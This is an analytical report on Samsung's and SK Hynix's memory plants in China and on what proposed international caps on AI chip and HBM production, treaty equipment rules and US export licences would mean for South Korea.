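# South Korea's chip plants and chip sales in China as a constraint on capping AI chip output

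## South Korea's memory industry and its three plants in China

Two South Korean companies, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, supply roughly three-quarters of the world's DRAM, the working memory of computers, and more than half of its NAND, the flash memory in phones and storage drives, according to AMRO's *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026). (AMRO is an intergovernmental office that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies.) Samsung and SK Hynix also make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which AI processors need. South Korea exported $173.4 billion of chips in 2025, 24.4 percent of its total exports. Samsung runs a large plant in China, at Xi'an, and SK Hynix runs two, at Wuxi and Dalian.

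Governments that wanted to slow the growth of AI could agree on an output cap, which would limit how many AI accelerators (the chip packages that train and run AI models) or how much HBM companies may make in a given period. No such cap is in force. A cap on HBM could hardly work without South Korea, which might refuse to join for fear of what its companies would lose in China. How seriously to take that fear depends first on what the three plants make and what they are worth.

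### From wafer to accelerator

Chip factories, or fabs, make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that in most modern plants measure 12 inches across. Over several hundred steps, machines lay down films, print circuit patterns on them and etch the patterns in. The work takes place in a cleanroom, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. The company then cuts each wafer into chips, or dies, and packages and tests them. Wafer work is called the "front end" and packaging the "back end", and a company may do the two in different countries. Analysts measure a fab's capacity by the number of wafers it can process in a month. The number of saleable chips also depends on the yield, the share of good dies on each wafer.

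DRAM loses its contents when the power goes off. Manufacturers shrink its circuits with each generation, and the recent generations are called 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, with 1c the newest. NAND keeps its contents without power. Its makers add capacity mainly by stacking more layers of memory cells, so each generation is identified by its number of layers. Samsung has gone from 128 layers to 236 and is now moving to 286.

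HBM is a stack of several DRAM dies, joined by electrodes that run vertically through the silicon. The stack sits beside a processor in the same package. In the prospectus for its US share listing, *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), SK Hynix said that HBM is more complex to make than traditional DRAM and uses more wafers and specialised packaging materials. "Ordinary memory" here means NAND and all DRAM other than HBM.

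The processor beside the HBM is a leading-edge logic chip, which computes rather than stores data and is made with the most advanced manufacturing processes. The Taiwanese company TSMC accounts for over 90 percent of production at that level, according to AMRO. Samsung also makes logic chips under contract, on a much smaller scale.

SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron are the established makers of HBM. SK Hynix took 56.4 percent of world HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC in SK Hynix's prospectus. AMRO expects Micron to reach 20 to 25 percent of HBM capacity. The Chinese memory maker CXMT and electronics group Huawei are trying to develop their own HBM.

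### Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian

SK Hynix lists the products and opening dates of its fabs but not their capacities. The usable output figures come from the trade press and from TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm whose news service also passes on Korean reporting. The shares of output, investments and earnings in the table below come from TrendForce's *Memory Giants’ China Investments Soar in 2025* (2026), which draws its financial figures from the two companies' annual business reports. At the exchange rate in SK Hynix's prospectus, a trillion won is about $656 million.

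| | Xi'an | Wuxi | Dalian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Samsung | SK Hynix | SK Hynix (Solidigm) |
| Product | NAND | DRAM | NAND |
| Start | Second fab opened 2020 | Fabs opened 2006 and 2019 | Bought from Intel, December 2021 |
| Wafers a month, 2026 | About 140,000 | 180,000 to 200,000 | About 100,000 |
| Process | 236 layers, moving to 286 | 1a for about 90 percent of output | About 100 or 192 layers (accounts differ) |
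| Share of owner's world output, 2025 | 30–35 percent of NAND | 35–40 percent of DRAM | 40–45 percent of NAND |
| Investment in 2025 | 465 billion won | 581 billion won | 441 billion won |
| Subsidiary's 2025 results | Revenue 8.64 trillion won, net profit 1.11 trillion | No separate figure | No separate figure |

The last row has blanks because SK Hynix reports its whole business as a single segment, so its prospectus gives no profit for either plant.

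Samsung has two fabs at its Xi'an site. The second reached full production in March 2022, when the trade news site SemiMedia (2022) reported a combined 250,000 wafers a month. Later figures are far lower. TrendForce's *Samsung Xi’an NAND Output Reportedly Dips 5%–6% Amid 200+ Layer Shift* (2026) gives about 150,000, less 5 to 6 percent while some lines are down for an upgrade. Korean reports from November 2026, cited in 凤凰网's *三星西安V9闪存月产能拟一年扩至5万片，中国NAND格局生变* (2026), put the total at about 100,000 once the next conversion ends.

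The Xi'an plant is probably not in decline, despite the apparent fall in its wafer counts. NAND with more layers needs more processing steps, so each wafer occupies the machines for longer, but each finished wafer also holds more data. Samsung's 286-layer generation has 50 percent more storage capacity than the 236-layer one. Wafer counts from different years are therefore a poor guide to how much memory Xi'an produces. The trade press may also not be counting the same production lines each time.

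Samsung finished the first phase of its conversion, from 128 to 236 layers, in March 2026. Accounts of the next step differ. The Korean journalist 권 (2026), in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진*, relayed a Reuters report that Samsung planned to make 5,000 wafers a month of 286-layer NAND in December 2026 and 40,000 a month one year later. In the November reports, production rises from 10,000 to 50,000 within a year. Samsung told Reuters that it was neither expanding capacity nor building a new fab. The company had largely avoided major investment in Xi'an from after its 2019 spending until 2023, so the 465 billion won it invested in 2025, two-thirds more than the year before, was a return to investing there. The Xi'an subsidiary's own profit would have covered that sum more than twice.

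The Wuxi plant, about 140 kilometres from Shanghai, is the older base. SemiMedia's *SK hynix completes Wuxi DRAM fab upgrade, enabling advanced 1a process production* (2026) gives its capacity as 180,000 to 190,000 wafers a month. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly to Double DRAM Capacity to 1M Monthly Wafers* (2026) gives around 200,000, or 36 percent of the company's total of some 550,000. SK Hynix announced in January 2024 that it would convert the plant from the 1z process to 1a, and the work took two years, according to SemiWiki (2026). The conversion lets Wuxi make DDR5, the current standard for server and PC memory, in volume.

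SK Hynix's dependence on its Wuxi plant should fall. The company has told suppliers that it wants to make about a million DRAM wafers a month by 2030, with much of the growth at Yongin in Korea. If Wuxi stayed at 200,000 a month, its share of the total would drop to about a fifth.

SK Hynix acquired the Dalian plant when it bought Intel's entire NAND and storage-drive business, including the patents and research staff. It paid $6.6 billion in December 2021 and another $2.2 billion in March 2025, so the $8.8 billion total covers more than the fab. SK Hynix runs the business through a US subsidiary, Solidigm, which sells drives to data centres and has no other NAND plant. China's competition regulator approved the deal with conditions on pricing and production.

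Dalian's existing fab processes about 100,000 wafers a month, and a second would add 50,000, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Restarts Dalian Fab 2, Targets 1H27 Mass Production* (2026). SK Hynix began building the second fab in May 2022, stopped during a slump in memory prices, and resumed work in the first half of 2026. The same article, which draws on the Seoul Economic Daily, says Dalian makes mature NAND with around 100 layers, using an Intel design. Reuters reports that the plant makes 192-layer NAND and is moving to 240 layers or more. The plant may well make several generations of NAND at once.

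Estimates of the share of SK Hynix's NAND made in Dalian vary widely. The Diplomat's *US Policy Shift Complicates South Korean Semiconductor Operations in China* put the share at 20 percent in September 2025, half of TrendForce's estimate for the same year. The higher figures seem safer to use, because AMRO's range of 35 to 37 percent is much closer to TrendForce's estimate.

### Where the HBM comes from

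The Xi'an and Dalian plants do not make HBM, because they produce NAND and HBM consists of DRAM. SK Hynix's prospectus lists the Wuxi plant only as a DRAM fab, and the company does not explicitly say that Wuxi makes no dies for HBM. However, its account of its investments suggests that it makes those dies elsewhere. It assigns its newest fab, M15X at Cheongju in Korea, to "next-generation DRAMs such as HBM", and it began feeding wafers into M15X in the first quarter of 2026.

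Korea is also the only location whose process generations fit the HBM used in current and coming accelerators. *Fab Tracker February 2026* (2026), an industry survey, reports that SK Hynix is concentrating its spending on HBM at 1b and 1c, one and two generations ahead of what Wuxi runs. According to TrendForce (2026), 1c will supply the core dies for HBM4E, which SK Hynix plans to mass-produce in 2027. This evidence does not rule out that Wuxi made some older HBM dies.

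Stacking and packaging could happen in a different country from the wafer work, and SK Hynix owns a back-end plant in Chongqing, China, which it built to serve the growing NAND market. For HBM, it is building an advanced packaging plant in Cheongju, due for completion at the end of 2027, and another in Indiana, which should start operating in the second half of 2028.

Samsung's fabs in China make NAND, so its HBM must be made elsewhere. Samsung (2026) lists HBM4 among its main products and reports a first shipment of HBM4E samples, but doesn't name the plants that make them. Samsung's most advanced DRAM lines are at Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek in Korea, and SemiMedia reports that the company is adding 1c DRAM capacity there. Micron's large DRAM projects are in Japan, Taiwan and New York.

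Leading-edge logic is a simpler case. Samsung has lines in Korea and working fabs in Austin, Texas, and is building an advanced fab in nearby Taylor. SK Hynix has a small business making non-memory chips under contract. Culpium's *What SK Hynix's IPO Prospectus Doesn't Tell You*, an analysis of the share listing, mentions an early-stage joint venture of this kind in China. SK Hynix describes its contract capacity as 8-inch, a wafer size used for older, coarser chips.

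A cap on HBM and leading-edge logic would therefore limit production lines in Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the United States. It would not itself require Samsung or SK Hynix to process fewer wafers at Xi'an, Wuxi or Dalian. The plants would give Seoul a reason to refuse the cap only if someone else might act against them in response.

### Why a fab stays where it is

A modern fab costs $15 billion to $25 billion, by AMRO's estimate, and an owner who moved production elsewhere would lose much of that money, because the building, the cleanroom and the water and gas systems would stay behind. The machines can be moved. In 2025 SK Hynix shipped equipment from its Korean fabs to China and brought ageing machines back to Korea, according to a report in the Korean daily JoongAng Ilbo relayed by TrendForce. About 90 percent of those transactions involved Wuxi. But a relocated machine needs cleanroom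 space, installation and months of adjustment before yields recover.

Memory makers are mainly short of cleanroom space. SK Hynix started building its first fab at Yongin in February 2025 and expects to open the first cleanroom there in early 2027. The building alone will take about two years and cost 9.4 trillion won (about $6.2 billion), before any equipment. The key machines come from a few manufacturers in the Netherlands, the United States and Japan, and can take over a year to arrive in busy periods. Extending an existing site is faster. SK Hynix opened the cleanroom at M15X, one such extension, in October 2025 and began feeding in wafers the next quarter, though it expects to raise volume there only gradually.

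SK Hynix also has little spare capacity elsewhere. In September 2025 The Diplomat predicted that both firms would bring some production home, partly because SK Hynix had room to spare in its M16 fab. But SK Hynix's 2026 prospectus described its fabs as running at full capacity around the clock. Closing Wuxi while the other fabs are full would mean losing most of its output for years.

SK Hynix employs 11,333 of its 47,639 staff in China, close to a quarter, and Culpium lists this among the reasons the company will find it hard to break its ties there. Production experience also has to be passed on in person. Samsung already makes 286-layer NAND in South Korea, but since November 2026 it has been sending production engineers from Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek to Xi'an for the new 286-layer line there.

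A fab also needs constant upgrades. The price of a given amount of memory tends to fall over the years, so a manufacturer must cut its cost per bit just as fast to keep its margin. The Diplomat argues on this basis that, without upgrades, the Korean plants will lose customers to CXMT in DRAM and to YMTC, China's main NAND maker. Figures from the research firm Omdia, which 권 cites, show the Korean companies already losing market share in NAND. YMTC's share of the Chinese market rose from 28 percent in 2025 to 38.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung's fell from 36 to 33.5 percent and SK Hynix's from 20 to 17. Both Korean companies were still upgrading during that time, so US limits on equipment cannot fully explain the shift. China also subsidises its own chipmakers and presses local firms to buy from them.

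An outdated plant would probably be left selling general-purpose NAND. Bank of America found that the price of one common type fell by about 30 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while it expected prices for data-centre drives to keep rising. Samsung is converting its Xi'an plant to serve data centres.

### Book value and going-concern value

The book value of a plant is what the owner paid for it, less depreciation. SK Hynix depreciates its machinery in equal yearly amounts over 5 to 15 years, so a machine can have a book value of zero while it still makes chips. At the end of 2025, the company's plant and other long-term operating assets in China had a book value of 10.5 trillion won (about $6.9 billion), or 12 percent of its worldwide total of 85.6 trillion. A year earlier, they were worth 12.4 trillion out of 68 trillion, or 18 percent. The Chinese figure fell even though SK Hynix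 invested more than a trillion won in Wuxi and Dalian during the year, most likely because depreciation exceeded the new spending.

SK Hynix's Chinese plants accounted for 12 percent of its assets but, by TrendForce's estimates for the same year, made 35 to 40 percent of its DRAM and 40 to 45 percent of its NAND. Book value therefore looks like a bad measure of what the company has at stake in China. The comparison is a little unfair because the Korean total includes unfinished fabs that make nothing yet, but the gap is still very wide.

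The better measure is going-concern value, which is what the plant will earn if it keeps running, with later earnings counting for less than early ones. The Xi'an plant is a rough example, because its subsidiary's profit is public. If the plant kept earning its 2025 profit of 1.11 trillion won a year, ten years of profit would be worth about 6.8 trillion won today at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. If it could not upgrade and stopped making a profit after five years, the figure would be 4.2 trillion won. Samsung would lose 2.6 trillion won, about $1.7 billion, even if it kept all its machines.

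These sums assume steady profits, but memory profits vary widely from year to year. SK Hynix lost 9.1 trillion won in 2023. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was more than half its revenue for all of 2025. A subsidiary's accounts can also mislead, because when a plant sells to its parent company, its profit depends on the internal price.

TrendForce's *SK hynix’s Chongqing Sale Plan Signals a Global Production Reset* (2026) cites press reports that SK Hynix is considering selling all or part of its Chongqing packaging plant at a valuation of roughly $3 billion. The company reportedly invested between $1 billion and $1.5 billion there, so buyers seem ready to pay two to three times the original cost. SK Hynix says it has not decided anything. A fab would probably be harder to sell on such terms, because a Chinese buyer could not count on US permission to bring in American equipment.

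Dalian's second fab, by contrast, is built and paid for, but it will earn nothing until machines are installed, and US officials have held up approval for the American ones, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*.

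## What a cap on AI chip output would ask of South Korea

An output cap limits how much chipmakers produce, whoever the customer is. An HBM stack would count towards the limit whether SK Hynix sold it to Nvidia, sold it to a Chinese company or left it in a warehouse. Governments and researchers have come up with several other restrictions that resemble a cap but would leave Korean factories free to run at full capacity.

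An export control restricts who may buy chips, but it doesn't limit how many are made. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted sales of HBM to China, but Samsung and SK Hynix could still make as much HBM as they wanted and sell it elsewhere. In March 2026 US officials were considering a limit of 75,000 Nvidia H200 accelerators for each Chinese company, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). Even that numerical limit would apply only to purchases and leave production uncapped. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that H200s for China use up logic wafers, HBM or packaging capacity that would otherwise go into chips for US customers. If so, refusing the Chinese orders would mainly change where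 the chips went, with much less effect on how many were made.

Buyers have also found ways round export controls, some of which would not work against a cap. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks from Samsung before the 2024 rule took effect. Several Taiwanese companies then reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors, so that it would pass as part of a finished chip and could be removed in China. Under a cap on HBM, inspectors would count each stack at the factory, so disguising it later would not help the buyer. Buyers could still stockpile before the cap began.

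Under production monitoring, inspectors record chips as factories make them and track them to a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats this as a way to locate the world's AI computers. A cap would need monitoring, but a government can monitor a factory without limiting its output.

A limit on training compute restricts how many calculations a developer may use to train one AI model, but not how many chips manufacturers may make. A company could still buy a million accelerators to run existing models, so the limit would hurt HBM makers only if their customers decided they needed fewer chips.

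### The written proposals

Few people have worked out a cap in any detail. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only two of which include caps on chip production. It judges the proposals on technical feasibility and leaves out "legal, commercial, and sovereignty frictions", which a Korean government would worry about most.

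The more detailed of the two is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. The last paragraph of Article VI, on chip production, would allow but not require the Council to limit the total number of AI chips made each year, so that no country can stockpile chips, leave the treaty and race ahead. The draft has no formula for dividing the limit among countries or companies. Because the limit would apply to AI chips, it would restrict HBM only indirectly.

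Other clauses would affect Samsung and SK Hynix even if the Council never set a limit. Monitoring would start when chips, including HBM, are fabricated, and any plant that inspectors could not track would have to stop producing AI chips. South Korea would have to open its HBM fabs to inspectors who answer to Washington and Beijing. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. The Korean companies would have particular reason to worry about this because AI Frontiers puts the Chinese memory maker CXMT only three to four years behind them in HBM.

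Article VI also requires the Council's consensus for any sale or transfer of equipment for making AI chips, even within a member country. If HBM equipment counts, SK Hynix would need the consent of both the United States and China to install a new machine on an HBM line in Cheongju. China would therefore gain a veto over what the Korean companies install in Korea, while the United States already has a large say over what they install in China. Scher and colleagues want the stricter rule for equipment because AI chips last only a few years, but a factory can keep making them for much longer. They fear that a country might join, build up its own supply chain and then withdraw.

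Seoul would probably resist this clause the most. A seat on the Council would make it easier to accept, since South Korea would then have a veto too. Under the proposal, the Council might admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", and South Korea has a strong claim to be one of them because it makes most of the world's HBM.

Article VI could also benefit South Korea. It would let chips other than AI chips, and the equipment to make them, move between member countries without restriction. If China joined, the treaty would not limit Korean sales of ordinary memory there, though the United States could still keep its own export controls.

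Article VIII restricts research, including "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components". A technical body would decide which projects to monitor and which to ban. HBM is such a component, so the body could stop work on the generation after the coming HBM4E. The draft leaves open whether mastering a process that competitors already use counts as an "advancement". If it does not count, CXMT could spend the years of the freeze catching up with two Korean companies that were not allowed to advance.

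*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes production quotas in a larger system for pausing AI development. The system also relies on limits built into the chips, hardware tracking and export controls, and the paper says these parts must work together. As examples of governments that would give production quotas to their own manufacturers, it names the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but not China. These governments would coordinate through an international agreement or a "Chip Producers Alliance". The proposal is modeled partly on OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and partly on the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on expected legitimate need.

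Under this scheme Seoul would license Samsung and SK Hynix to produce up to a set amount. The companies would record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger, and inspectors would compare the ledger with factory output and shipping data. A company that exceeded its quota could lose its licence, pay fines or be cut off from chipmaking tools. The proposal also cites the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, under which the government paid farmers to grow less, as a precedent for mixing penalties with incentives. Seoul could presumably compensate its chipmakers in the same way.

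The paper does not make clear whether the quotas would cover HBM. Its examples of high-performance chips are processors, which TSMC mostly makes in Taiwan. A Korean quota for processors alone would cover little more than Samsung's small contract chipmaking business, so South Korea's place on the list makes most sense if HBM is also covered.

A third proposal goes further than the first two. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause in producing new AI computing hardware.

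| | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's position | Founding member with a veto | Not among the producers named | Part of a worldwide pause |
| What counts | AI chips | High-performance AI chips | New AI computing hardware |
| Ceiling | Optional; replacement and modest growth | Adjustable national quotas | Zero |
| Main demand on Samsung and SK Hynix | Open HBM fabs to inspectors; get US and Chinese consent for new HBM tools | Obtain licences and record wafer batches, if HBM counts | Stop making HBM for new accelerators |

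### Whether China is a member

China is unlikely to join a cap at the moment. Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in AI development in September 2026 because America must stay ahead of China. The executive who had proposed the slowdown conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be possible. Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

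SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron hold 97 percent of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers, so a cap that froze current shares would leave China with 3 percent at most. Negotiators would probably have to offer China a larger quota to get it to join. If the total stayed fixed, the increase would have to come from the three companies' shares, including those of South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung.

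A producers' alliance without China would spare Seoul both that bargain and the Chinese veto, but it could not control what Chinese companies made. AI Frontiers estimates, while stressing that the figure is very uncertain, that China will produce about 7 million units of HBM in 2026, enough for some 600,000 accelerators of roughly the H100's performance. (The article calls these units "dies", but at eight stacks per accelerator its arithmetic works only if they are whole stacks.) That output would still fall far short of Chinese demand, so for now a cap without China could hold back most of the world's supply, though it would become less effective as CXMT grew.

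How much such an alliance would disrupt Korean business in China depends on its trade rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues combine their quotas with export controls that would cover high-performance AI chips but not ordinary memory. The treaty by Scher and colleagues is much stricter towards countries that stay out. Members would need authorisation to sell them non-AI chips made with processes at least as advanced as 28 nanometres, which logic chips reached around 2011. Memory makers name their processes differently, but they describe all their recent DRAM as "10-nanometre class", so it would almost certainly fall under the rule. NAND is less clear, because its makers count layers instead of nanometres. If an alliance without China copied this clause, Samsung and SK Hynix would need permission for much of what they now sell there.

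### What inspectors would count

It would be simplest to count finished accelerators. The Korean companies would then need no quota for HBM, and the cap would affect them by reducing orders from Nvidia and other customers. But memory makers could keep producing HBM and store it, and a country that left the agreement could then quickly assemble accelerators from the stockpile. The limit in the draft treaty is supposed to prevent such a rapid buildup, so a cautious negotiator would want to count HBM as well.

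US law already has a workable test for an HBM stack. The 2024 export rule covers any stack that moves more than 2 gigabytes of data per second for each square millimetre of its area, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A stack of 100 square millimetres would be covered above 200 gigabytes per second. But stacks differ in speed and in the number of dies they contain, so a limit on the number of stacks would encourage manufacturers to make each one taller and faster. Negotiators could avoid this by capping total memory capacity or bandwidth instead.

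They would also have to decide which country's quota an HBM stack counted toward. SK Hynix plans to package HBM in Indiana from 2028, presumably with dies made in Korea. If stacks counted toward the quota of the country where they were packaged, the company could shift part of its output from the Korean quota to the American one.

Wafers are the hardest unit to count, but they would give the earliest warning. TrendForce cites a projection that nearly 40 percent of SK Hynix's DRAM output will be tied to HBM by 2027. Inspectors could tell HBM wafers from the rest because the dies need vertical connections that ordinary DRAM mostly lacks. A ceiling on HBM wafers would then apply in Korea but not at Wuxi. Only a ceiling on all DRAM wafers would directly limit production at Wuxi. None of the proposals includes such a ceiling, which would also cut the supply of memory for phones and PCs. A ceiling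 on DRAM would not affect the NAND plants at Xi'an and Dalian.

### How tight the ceiling is

Scher and colleagues want a limit that allows for "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion". In a fast-growing industry, such a limit might be strict. Suppose, for illustration, that output has doubled every year and that an accelerator lasts five years. The chips due for retirement next year were made four years ago and equal only one-sixteenth of this year's output, or about 6 percent. If the Council instead let manufacturers replace one-fifth of all chips in service, the ceiling would be about 39 percent of this year's output, because the total stock would be 1.94 times that output. Either ceiling would mean a steep cut for Samsung and SK Hynix, though the second is about six times as high as the first.

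A freeze at current output would be milder but would still disrupt the companies' plans. TrendForce reports that SK Hynix has opened a second cleanroom at M15X in Cheongju and started installing equipment there two months early, so that the site can meet demand for next-generation HBM until its new fab at Yongin is ready. Under a freeze, SK Hynix would have to use any extra capacity for ordinary DRAM or leave it idle.

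The choice of base year would also set the two Korean companies against each other. SK Hynix, the market leader, would want quotas based on past sales. Samsung, which is trying to catch up, would prefer a later base year or quotas based on capacity. If Seoul received a single national quota, it would have to settle the dispute itself.

A complete halt would cost the companies most, but Barnett and colleagues consider it easier to verify than a ceiling. They see no technical obstacle to other countries confirming from satellite images and electricity use that a fab has shut down. They think that inspecting working fabs, for example to check that they stay below a maximum number of chips, would still take significant effort to implement.

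This advantage mostly disappears for memory, because HBM and ordinary DRAM share processes. TrendForce cites projections that SK Hynix's newest DRAM process, 1c, would supply about 34 percent of the company's DRAM in the last quarter of 2026. HBM made with 1c does not enter mass production until 2027, so most of that output presumably goes into ordinary memory. A satellite could show that a DRAM fab was running but not whether it had stopped making HBM dies. South Korea would have to let inspectors in or shut down fabs that also supply the world's servers and phones.

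### Would a machine for Wuxi count?

A ceiling on accelerators or HBM would not affect the three plants in China, but rules on equipment might, because the plants need a steady supply of new machines. Suppose China has joined the treaty and SK Hynix wants to send a new etching machine to Wuxi. The treaty would allow the shipment without further approval unless the machine counts as AI chip-making equipment, in which case the United States and China must both agree.

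The draft defines AI chip-making equipment as "equipment used to fabricate, test, assemble, or package AI chips" and gives lithography, deposition and etching machines as examples. The full list would go in an annex, which has not been written. HBM may not count as an AI chip under the draft, because it stores data and the draft defines AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations." But Article VI includes HBM fabrication in the production that inspectors would monitor, so the annex would very likely cover HBM equipment.

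The word "used" is harder to interpret, because it could refer to what a particular machine will make or to what that type of machine can make. Under the first reading, the Wuxi machine could be shipped, because the plant makes general-purpose DRAM, as SemiWiki reports. Under the second, it probably could not, because HBM dies are DRAM dies and factories make both with largely the same kinds of equipment. AI Frontiers describes CXMT as making an early generation of HBM, and developing a later one, with imported lithography machines and other American and Japanese tools. A plant as modern as Wuxi could presumably make some generation of HBM dies too.

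Scher and colleagues would have good reason to prefer the stricter reading. A modern DRAM fab in China is the kind of capacity they fear a country could turn to AI chips after leaving the treaty. They also tell the Council to consider the risk of diversion or withdrawal before it approves a transfer. Beijing would be unlikely to object to new equipment at Wuxi, so in practice the decision would lie with Washington.

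A sensible compromise would be for the annex to restrict the machines that HBM production needs and ordinary DRAM production does not, above all those that stack and join the dies. It could let ordinary DRAM tools through on condition that inspectors can visit Wuxi and confirm that nobody has installed a stacking line. A Chinese company could still buy DRAM dies from Wuxi and stack them elsewhere, but it would need dies designed for stacking, which inspectors could look for.

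There is a much stronger case for exempting machines for the NAND plants at Xi'an or Dalian, because accelerators contain no NAND. NAND drives do hold data in AI data centres, and the draft's broad term "AI hardware" might cover them, but the rule on transfers applies only to AI chips and the equipment to make them. NAND tools are therefore exempt if the rule is read as classifying equipment by its use. If it is read as classifying equipment by type, it could still cover some of them, because deposition and etching machines are essential to NAND too. Al Ramiah and colleagues would track an even wider range of equipment, including advanced ion implanters, measuring instruments and the machines that bond one wafer to another. The Chinese company YMTC already bonds wafers to make NAND, so a future upgrade at Xi'an might need a machine on that list, though tracking a machine is much less of a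 burden than needing permission to move it.

If negotiators copied the definition of an advanced chip from US export law, a treaty about AI accelerators would restrict equipment for a Korean plant that makes no part of them, because the definition depends on how advanced a chip is and not on whether it has anything to do with AI. NAND counts as advanced from 128 layers, and DRAM counts if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if it exceeds a certain density (Holland & Knight, 2024). Xi'an's NAND, at 236 layers, is well above the threshold, and Wuxi's 1a DRAM probably counts as advanced too. Dalian's NAND would count if it has 192 layers, as Reuters reports, but not if it has around 100, as the other accounts say.

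Used machines would be a problem under almost any definition. SK Hynix regularly moves equipment between its Korean fabs and Wuxi. An etching machine that had spent three years on HBM dies in Korea would count as equipment "used to fabricate" them, even if it would make only ordinary DRAM in China. The company would need either an exemption for repurposed machines or the Council's approval for each move.

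The list of restricted equipment would probably grow too. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that developers will need less and less computing power to build dangerous AI. Smaller and simpler fabs would then become a concern, and they suggest tracking chipmaking equipment more closely as that happens. A DRAM machine that was exempt when South Korea signed the treaty might need approval a few years later, so Seoul would probably want the exemption for Wuxi written into the treaty itself, where the technical body could not change it.

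## The US permissions that keep the plants equipped

The US government controls much of the equipment that the three Korean chip plants in China may receive, and since the start of 2026 it has set the terms one year at a time. SK Hynix, for example, already needs US consent to send many machines to its Wuxi plant, even though there is no treaty on AI chips.

### How American rules reach a Korean plant

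Washington has power over the plants because they use American equipment. The Dalian plant, for example, uses machines from the American toolmakers Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, according to 권.

If an etching machine at Samsung's Xi'an plant needs a new part from Lam Research in California, Lam, as the exporter, has to obtain US authorisation to ship it. The controls that the US Commerce Department introduced in October 2022 require this because the plant is in China and makes NAND that counts as advanced under US law. An American engineer who flies in to fit the part may need authorisation too, because the rules also restrict the help that US citizens and residents may give to advanced chipmaking in China. Samsung's Korean nationality makes no difference, because the controls apply to any facility physically in China, whoever owns it (Hawkins and Lee, 2025, *U.S. pulls TSMC's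 waiver for China shipments of chip supplies*).

US law can also cover a foreign machine that contains American parts or depends on American technology. Suppliers such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan therefore faced new uncertainty when Washington changed the terms in 2025.

Fabs are unusually vulnerable to this kind of control because they need regular imports of spare parts, chemicals and other supplies. If deliveries stopped, a plant would probably have trouble operating long before its machines wore out.

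### A standing permission becomes a yearly one

The Commerce Department designed the 2022 controls to hold back China's own chipmakers, and it gave the Korean plants a temporary exemption. In 2023 it replaced the exemption with validated end-user (VEU) status, which let suppliers ship to named plants without a licence for each shipment. The Dalian plant had this status through a designation the department originally gave to Intel.

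VEU status had no expiry date. In return for it, the companies met security requirements and disclosed certain information to the US government. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK hynix 2026 licenses for chipmaking tool shipments* reports that the status never covered extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Samsung and SK Hynix use EUV for their newest DRAM, so this exclusion limited the technology Wuxi could use even with VEU status.

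The arrangement lasted about two years. In late August 2025 the department announced that it would revoke the Korean plants' VEU status effective 31 December, calling the status a loophole that put American companies at a competitive disadvantage. Within days it had also told TSMC that its Nanjing plant would lose the same privilege. But Nanjing had only about 3 percent of TSMC's capacity, while Wuxi makes more than a third of SK Hynix's DRAM.

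Without VEU status, each supplier would have had to apply for individual approvals. The department estimated that the change would add 1,000 licences a year for Samsung and SK Hynix, and officials were soon looking for ways to reduce the paperwork. Their solution appears to be the annual licence, which covers a year's equipment in one approval but limits the quantities. On 30 December 2025, one day before the two companies' VEU status ended, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard carried a Reuters report that both had received licences for 2026.

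Those licences expire on 31 December 2026. In mid-October, according to 권, Washington had not yet issued Dalian's licence for 2027, and according to Nam, SK Hynix was still in talks on the next year's permits in early November. The 2026 licences came just as late, so the delay need not mean a refusal. But it makes planning difficult, because machines take a year or more to deliver and a company may have to order one for China before it knows the terms of the licence under which the machine will ship.

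### Maintaining a plant without improving it

The annual licences let suppliers send a plant what it needs to continue its existing production. The Commerce Department announced in August 2025 that it does not intend to license equipment that would add capacity or upgrade a plant's technology.

The limits on quantity help enforce this. If a plant could import any number of "replacement" machines, it could expand by keeping the old ones running beside them. Upgrades are harder to police because a new machine often does more than the worn-out one it replaces.

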